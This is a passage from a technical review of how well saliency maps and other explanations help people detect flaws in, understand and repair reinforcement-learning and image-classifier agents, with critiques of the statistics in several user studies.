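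The most direct evidence on this objection comes from image classifiers. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of bug and checked whether saliency maps revealed them.

| Planted bug | What the maps showed |
|---|---|
| Every bird on a sky background, every dog in a bamboo forest | The background was marked |
| 10% of the training labels swapped | Maps of mislabelled images looked much the same as with correct labels |
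| Learned weights replaced by random ones, from the top layer down | Several methods, including guided backpropagation, barely reacted |
| Images of a kind the network had not trained on | Maps often looked like those from a suitable network, though most pixel rankings were unrelated |

The network with the background bug labelled empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, which confirmed the flaw before Adebayo and colleagues judged the maps. They compared the maps with two versions of the right answer. The first marked the whole background and nothing else, and most methods reached a structural similarity of 0.44 to 0.70 with it. The second was more lenient. It weighted the background by the method's own map of that background without the animal, so it partly compared each method with itself. VarGrad scored 0.98 on the second version but only 0.075 on the first.

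The result for swapped labels may not mean that the maps failed. A network that has learned to call a particular bird a dog may still base its answer on the bird, and a faithful map would then mark the bird whether or not the labels were swapped. A planted bug tests a visualisation only if we know that the bug should change it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to rate, as quality testers, whether a company should sell each classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With three saliency methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for the sound network and 2, 2 and 3 for the network with the background bug. Most people noticed that the flawed network's maps did not mark what they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected the other faulty networks more firmly, mainly because the predicted labels were wrong. This supports the decision in both Atari studies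 to match how well the agents play, because viewers who can see an agent losing may not need the visualisations to judge it.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the objection itself. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images of one class, so that a network could use the addition as a shortcut. They measured reliance on the shortcut with

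SC = P(the network chooses class j after the signal is added)

where j is the class that went with the signal in training. The probability is taken over images that the network had not assigned to j. A network counted as flawed above 0.85 and as sound below 0.1. The same check would suit the hint-pixel agents. A researcher could light the pixel for another action and record how often the agent switches to it.

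They then compared maps using structural similarity. The table shows two of their methods on hand X-rays, where the network estimated a patient's age group and the tag was the shortcut.

| Maps compared | Desirable result | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network on tagged images, with an ideal map of the tag | High | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Flawed and sound networks on untagged images | Low | 0.37 | 0.75 |
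| Flawed and sound networks on tagged images | Low | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Sound network on tagged images, with an ideal map of the tag | Low | 0.56 | 0.61 |

When the images contained the tag, the flawed network's maps marked it. The sound network's maps also marked it to a large extent, even though that network did not use the tag. Someone who looked at only one network could therefore suspect a shortcut that did not exist. Control agents, like those in the hint-pixel experiment, guard against this mistake.

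Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the untagged images that the maps do not warn of an unknown shortcut, but the figures only partly support this. A similarity of 0.37 is weak by the paper's rule of thumb, so the gradient maps of the two networks did differ. We would need to know how much the maps of two sound networks differ before treating that difference as a warning sign, and even then a viewer might not know what it meant. The blurred background was harder still to detect, because the methods struggled to reveal it even when the researchers knew it was there.

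They also ran a study in which 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same 1-to-5 scale. Half of the conditions included a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives median ratings.

| What people saw | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
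| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly the output depends on a concept named in advance, such as the tag. With a warning, they were the only method that led people to reject the flawed network. Without a warning, the saliency maps lowered the flawed network's median rating from 4 to 3, which is still neutral. Olson and colleagues' participants were in a situation closer to that of the people who had a warning, so their 90% is weak evidence of how often people would notice a flaw they were not expecting.

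### A reply from trained classifiers

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often do contain evidence of an unknown shortcut, even if people cannot see it. For each shortcut, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks to recognise simple shapes. Instead of asking people to judge the explanations, they used those from 70 networks of each kind to train a classifier to tell flawed networks from sound ones. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining networks, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

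Heatmaps scored 0.80 when the shortcut was a small square, 0.83 for a stripe and 0.72 for noise over the whole image. For images of the affected class, the scores were 0.84 to 0.90 even when the shortcut was absent.

They also criticised the earlier similarity measures, using an invented set of perfect heatmaps and another of pure noise. The measure for known shortcuts gave the perfect set 1.000 and the noise 0.965, which hardly separates them. Their own score gave 0.82 and 0.51.

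The earlier study may therefore have underestimated how much information the maps contain. But the classifier learned from many labelled examples of the same shortcut, which someone debugging a single network for an unknown shortcut would not have. Repeating the test on Atari would also take a lot of compute, since it would mean training hundreds of agents, and a single ship-blind agent took 160 million steps.

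### Repairing the agent

A viewer may correctly identify a flaw without being able to fix it. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose scoring explanation methods by the repairs they make possible. They describe the design of a benchmark, EvalXRL, but report no results. Its candidate environments are a small grid with treasures and pits, data-centre cooling and traffic-light control, none of which is an Atari game.

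In each trial, a coding agent based on a large language model receives a broken agent, its source code and one explanation method. It can use the method repeatedly, change the code and retrain the agent. A separate program, which the coding agent cannot alter, then measures how well the repaired agent performs:

score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_sound − P_broken)

where P is performance on the task and the main score is limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the broken agent earns 20 points, the sound one 100 and the repaired one 80. The score is then 60/80 = 0.75.

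The coding agent might have found the bug by reading the code, so the design includes a baseline without an explanation method. If the coding agent reaches 60 points in the baseline, the baseline score is 0.5 and the method gets credit only for the extra 0.25. An oracle condition gives the coding agent a plain description of the fault, and the score there should show how much of the difficulty remains once the cause is known. Rachum and colleagues plan at least six runs for each combination of fault and method.

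They expect some methods to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause. In the Space Invaders study, a possible precedent, fewer people identified the flawed agent after seeing similar real frames, although the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

The objection about chosen faults would also apply to EvalXRL. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that their bugs are synthetic and good results on them may not carry over to bugs in deployed systems. They also note that a language model may have memorised common bugs during training, and that it may interpret explanations differently from a person.

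Saliency maps are among the methods listed, but many of the planned faults would leave them little to highlight. One fault makes the agent value future rewards too little, and others distort the reward. These faults affect what the agent tries to achieve and need not correspond to any region of its input. Saliency maps are better suited to a fault in a specific input, such as a temperature sensor that reads five degrees too high. For Atari, researchers could plant faults with a known location on the screen, such as hint pixels, and measure how well the repaired agent plays once the hints are gone.

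## What people learn from the pictures

In the planted-fault studies, people had to pick out a flawed agent. Usually nobody knows whether an agent is flawed, and people look at pictures of its features to understand it. Researchers have used three methods to judge how well the pictures help. They have asked viewers whether they like a picture or feel they understand it, and they have compared the picture with where human players look. They have also tested whether it lets viewers predict something about the agent that they could not predict before, and only these predictions can be checked against the agent.

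### Ratings and predictions

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a survey that used both ratings and questions with right answers. People watched short videos of Pac-Man agents that valued different things, such as normal pills or power pills. They earned 30 cents for each agent they got right. They also rated statements such as "The videos helped me to recognize agent strategies," which someone who had misread every agent could still agree with.

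Xiong and colleagues warn that people tend to favour simple explanations, so relying heavily on human evaluation can reward persuasiveness. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add that ratings may depend on who answers and how the question is worded. They want researchers to measure whether an explanation changes what people can do, and suggest several tasks for measuring it.

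| Task | Question for the viewer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | What will the agent do now? | The answer may be easy to guess, and one action reveals little about a long game |
| Goal | Which reward did the agent learn to maximise? | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | What is the agent trying to do over the next few moves? | Nobody has an agreed definition of a sub-goal |
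| Counterfactual | What change to the state would make the agent act differently? | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |

A task is unfair if the explanation contains the answer. For example, a frame altered to change the agent's action reveals the answer to the counterfactual question. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend a condition without an explanation, because people may do well from knowing the game alone. They suggest a plain description of the agent's next action could sometimes serve as this baseline.

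### Predicting the next move

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), Iyer, Li and colleagues tested their object-masking maps with 40 people, using an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man. These maps score whole objects instead of pixels.

In the first task, participants watched a five-second clip and decided whether three saliency maps came from it. They were right 61.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. The reported area under the curve of 0.81 for separating matching from non-matching maps is based on the pooled answers of all 40 people, so it overstates how well one viewer could do.

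The wrong maps came from clips in which Ms. Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so people could not identify the right map from her position alone, though they might have done so from the positions of the ghosts. A program that drew every object in grey without using any information from the agent could have passed this test, so the test shows only that people could relate the maps to the game.

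In the second task, participants watched a clip that stopped just before an important move, then predicted the move. Half saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw the corresponding saliency maps. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%. With only 20 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +9 percentage points, so the maps could have helped or harmed a little. The map group also didn't see the screenshots, which showed the walls and made the objects easy to identify. A better test of what the maps add would have shown them alongside the screenshots.

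In one clip, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Among people who saw screenshots, 75% expected her to go left, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry. Among those who saw maps, 60% expected her to go down, which is what she did. The maps seem to have corrected what people would otherwise have assumed from knowing the game. But the screenshot group did better on another clip, and no difference on a single clip is convincing after allowing for the comparison of ten clips.

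Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, studied 124 people without AI training. The researchers used a simple strategy game they had made, not an Atari game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four objects. Participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected from each action, and one saw both.

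People predicted each decision before seeing the explanation for it, so they could benefit only by learning something general from earlier explanations. Their accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group improved over time.

The participants also described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions. People who saw both saliency maps and bars scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The difference between everyone who saw the bars and everyone who did not was also significant (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for the maps was inconclusive (p = 0.086).

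The participants' descriptions suggest what they learned from each picture. The agent had learned to expect heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked an enemy. Eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the reward bars. About half the participants saw the bars, so if the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight had seen them would be about 1 in 256. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen saliency maps. A result of ten or more would occur by luck about 15% of the time.

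The researchers introduced the saliency maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which could lead people to mistake them for a record of the agent's attention.

### Choosing which frames to show

Anyone who shows saliency maps must also choose which frames to show. A 2021 online experiment with 133 people varied both the use of saliency maps and the choice of frames. It used three DQN agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. One agent learned from the normal score, another received rewards only for power pills, and a third received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

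Each person watched five short clips of each agent. Some saw clips from random moments, while others saw clips from moments when the choice of action mattered most, measured by

I(s) = q₁ − q₂

where q₁ and q₂ are the highest and second-highest Q-values in state s. A program also left out clips that were too similar to one another. Within each group, half the people saw the plain clips and half saw them with a saliency map in green.

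Participants chose up to three objects that they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. The researchers scored these choices against an answer key, adding points for correct objects and subtracting them for wrong ones. The table gives average totals for the three agents.

| Clips | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 2.55 |

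Choosing important moments clearly helped, but adding saliency maps did not. In a second task, participants chose which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf. With random clips, 54% of choices were correct without the maps and 65% with them, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

Fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers mentioned the green highlighting. In pilot studies, agents that had not yet learned what was important had maps that were bright in many places. Some people thought these agents were good because they seemed to be considering more information.

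The answer key was based mainly on the rewards, so a viewer could lose points by trusting a faithful map. An agent trained to eat power pills might find them by following a fixed route, depending little on the pixels that show them. A faithful map would then leave the power pills dark.

Questions about which agent is better also need a clear standard. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber and colleagues compared agents by score and survival time. Their agent that avoided ghosts had the lowest average score, 944 against 2,036 for the highest-scoring agent, but survived about nine times as long as the others.

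### Naming the agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that most earlier studies asked people to predict an agent's next action, although agents learn to maximise reward over a whole game. They therefore trained four DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards and tested whether people could tell what each agent was trying to achieve.

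| Goal | Reward during training |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each energy pill and each ghost eaten |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step without losing a life |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

They then compared four kinds of explanation.

- **A training video** shows what the agent did after a similar situation during training.
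- **Expected rewards** appear as a chart and a written description of the rewards the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps.
- **An action description** is a sentence that names the agent's next action.
- **A SARFA map** highlights the parts of the frame that most influence the next action.

The researchers selected 20 frames and generated explanations of all four agents for every frame, which gave 80 questions for each method. This is a careful design because someone who judged from the frame alone would be right one time in four on average, however they guessed.

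Each of the 100 participants answered four questions for every method, so each method received 400 answers. The last row of the table shows the result expected from guessing.

| Explanation | Average accuracy | People with at least one right | People with three or four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 53.0% | 91 | 44 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 87 | 9 |
| Action description | 28.7% | 72 | 8 |
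| SARFA map | 22.5% | 67 | 5 |
| Guessing | 25% | 68 | 5 |

The SARFA result looks worse than guessing, but the difference is within sampling error. If people guess independently, the standard error of the accuracy is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. About 95% of such experiments would give an accuracy between 20.8% and 29.2%, which includes the results for both SARFA and the action descriptions. The number of right answers per person with SARFA is also almost exactly what guessing would produce.

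Each person gave four of the 400 answers, so the answers are not really independent. Someone who misunderstands a method, for example, will tend to get several answers wrong. If the correlation between one person's answers is ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + 3ρ. The counts for the training videos imply a ρ of about 0.12, which would raise the standard error from 2.2 to 2.5 points. Five people also answered each question, so a single confusing map could affect five answers. Both effects widen the range of scores compatible with guessing and make it even harder to conclude that SARFA misled people.

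### Why only one method beat chance

Only the training videos beat chance for every goal, which is what Towers and colleagues mean when they say in their abstract that only one method did better than guessing. Expected rewards also scored well outside the range above, at 34.9%. With them, people identified the agent that tried to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but were close to chance on the other three goals. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign alone.

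Many people evidently missed even this clue. Someone who understood only the sign would always recognise the agent with negative rewards and would guess among the remaining three goals for the other agents. They would be right half the time overall, well above the 34.9% that people achieved.

The action descriptions also did well on only one goal, survival, with 46.5% accuracy. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred this answer. People chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 questions, or 36%, so they would have been right about 36% of the time for this agent even if their answers had nothing to do with the explanation. Their preference accounts for about half of the advantage over 25%.

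Even with videos, people's accuracy ranged from 40.5% for the agent that ate dots to 69.3% for the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts. They often mistook the first agent for the second. A short video of Ms. Pac-Man eating dots on her way to an energy pill would fit either goal.

With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. For the agent that tried to lose a life, for example, 37 of 100 answers were "eat dots". Towers and colleagues take these errors as a sign that people and networks disagree about which parts of a frame matter for a goal. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. If people chose at random among the four goals, the most common answer for each agent would have a 3/4 chance of being wrong, so the chance of it being wrong for all four would be (3/4)⁴, or about 32%.

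### Confidence and understanding

Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale, and the table combines the two highest levels. After finishing each method, they also rated how easy it was to identify the goal and how well the explanation helped them understand it.

| Explanation | Confident answers | Accuracy of those answers | Ease (1–5) | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
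| Training video | 68% | 57% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 45% | 37% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Action description | 55% | 28% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 47% | 24% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People were confident in nearly half of their answers with SARFA, but those answers were no more accurate than guesses. They rated the action descriptions almost as helpful for understanding the goal as the videos, although accuracy with the descriptions was 24 points lower. Expected rewards received the lowest ratings but led to the second-highest accuracy. A study using only these ratings would have ranked the methods wrongly.

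Confidence was a better guide to accuracy for the training videos. Excluding the five answers marked "very unconfident", accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. For action descriptions, only 21% of the 48 "very confident" answers were right. So people had some sense of whether they were right, but mainly when the explanation gave them useful information.

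Towers and colleagues also compared each person's total time with their accuracy and found a correlation of 0.325. They call this correlation weak and say that slower participants were not significantly more accurate. But with 100 people, a correlation of this size is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.001). Careful participants may have done better, or people who understood the task may have been willing to spend longer on it.

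The researchers report that some people found the task or the explanations confusing, that the survey had no attention check partway through, and that the agents sometimes made moves that did not suit their goals. These problems could have lowered the scores for SARFA. But the same people scored 53% with the videos, so general inattention cannot be the whole explanation.

### Whether the task is fair to a saliency map

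A SARFA map covers one decision, so it may not show the agent's long-term goal. Suppose an agent whose goal is to eat ghosts moves towards a blue ghost, while an agent whose goal is to survive moves away from one. In both cases, hiding the ghost makes the chosen move less attractive, so SARFA marks the ghost. The two maps could look the same even if both were perfectly faithful. To tell the goals apart, a viewer would also need to know which way each agent moved.

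Poor accuracy on this task is therefore evidence against using a few bright regions in a SARFA map to infer what the agent was trying to do, a common step in the claims that Atrey and colleagues collected. It is no evidence that the maps are unfaithful.

Researchers could test whether the maps contain enough information to identify the goal by training a classifier to predict it from many maps, as Cardozo and colleagues did for planted shortcuts. If the classifier did much better than 25%, people would be missing information in the maps. If it didn't, the maps would probably lack that information, and better instructions would not help.

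A counterfactual question would suit SARFA better. The researcher would show people the frame, the agent's move and the map, and ask which of two objects would change the move if it were removed. She could then remove each object from the game's state and see what the agent does. A control group would answer the same question without the map.

The training videos did best, but they record behaviour and don't show what the network relied on in a frame. They may suit someone who wants to know an agent's goal, but they would reveal little about whether the agent recognises ghosts by shape or by colour.

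### Predicting how a unit responds

Researchers can test synthesised images by asking people to use them to predict a unit's activation. Borowski and colleagues (2021) did this with a network that classifies photographs, not an Atari agent. They showed people images synthesised to excite a unit, then two photographs, and asked which photograph excited the unit more. People were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they saw natural images that excited the unit instead of synthesised ones, they were right 92% of the time.

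Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) gave people a harder task, also with an image classifier. They had to decide which of two patches in a photograph would change a unit's activation more when covered. They were right about two thirds of the time with synthesised images of what the unit responds to, about as often with natural ones, and 60% of the time when they saw neither. The synthesised images therefore helped somewhat, but no more than natural images did.

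We should expect less from the images synthesised for Atari agents, which are much harder to read. A fair test would compare a synthesised image with patches from real frames for the same unit, such as the submarine unit in the Atari Model Zoo. One group could see the synthesised image and another the patches, and both could then predict which of two new frames activates the unit more. The new frames should differ in only one object, because frames from the same game have so much in common that people might otherwise succeed by noticing something unrelated to the unit.

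### Comparing maps with human gaze

A third approach is to check whether a map is bright where human players look. Nikulin and colleagues used five games from Atari-HEAD, a collection of human play recorded with an eye tracker, to score the attention maps built into their agents. They describe the full collection as containing 44 hours of play from 16 games.

They used three measures. The simplest is the normalised scanpath saliency (NSS), which shifts and rescales the map to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where the player looked:

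NSS = Σ fᵢⱼ ŝᵢⱼ / Σ fᵢⱼ

Here ŝᵢⱼ is the rescaled map's value at a pixel, and fᵢⱼ is the number of times the player's gaze rested there. A random map scores about 0. If the NSS is 2, the map is on average two standard deviations brighter where the player looked than its overall mean.

Players look at some parts of the screen most of the time, so a map that is always bright there will score well without responding to anything in the frame. The shuffled area under the curve corrects for this by measuring how well the map separates the points where the player looked in this frame from points where players looked in other frames. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The third measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the map with a blurred version of the gaze points, and lower values are better.

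The table shows the first two measures for the main version of the agent and the version with sharper maps. Each value is an average over five agents.

| Game | Main version, NSS | Main version, shuffled | Sharper version, NSS | Sharper version, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.51 | 0.53 | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| Enduro | 1.59 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.63 | 0.52 | −0.14 | 0.61 |
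| Seaquest | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Space Invaders | 1.66 | 0.66 | −0.23 | 0.42 |

Four of these twenty scores are below chance, although Nikulin and colleagues write that all their models did better than random. On Enduro, a racing game, the main version had a high NSS but a shuffled score close to chance. Its maps were apparently bright where players usually look, but hardly followed their gaze from one frame to the next. On Ms. Pac-Man, the sharper version did better than chance on one measure but not on the other.

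The paper treats gaze data as ground truth, which is reasonable for predicting where people look. But when used to judge an explanation of an agent, gaze data shows only whether a map is plausible. People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so they have to move their eyes to collect it, while a DQN receives every pixel at once. People can also notice objects without looking straight at them, and may look at things that do not affect their next move.

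Comparing maps with human gaze can even favour the wrong map. A faithful map of the Breakout agent that relied on hint pixels would be bright on the hints, where a person playing the ordinary game would have no reason to look. The imagined program that paints a glow on the ball would probably match human gaze much better. Gaze data also comes from human play, which may include situations the agent never reaches.

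Human gaze is more useful for studying agents once other tests have given reason to trust the saliency maps. If a losing Seaquest agent's map is dark on the oxygen meter while human players keep checking it, a researcher could change the oxygen level in the game's state and see whether the agent reacts. Guo and colleagues (2021) compared Atari agents' saliency maps with models of human attention to ask how the differences might explain the agents' performance.

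Researchers can also use human gaze to train agents. Nikulin and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained a network to predict where players look, then used its predictions to help an agent imitate human play. Comparing such an agent's maps with human gaze would directly test whether the training had the intended effect, provided the maps were faithful.
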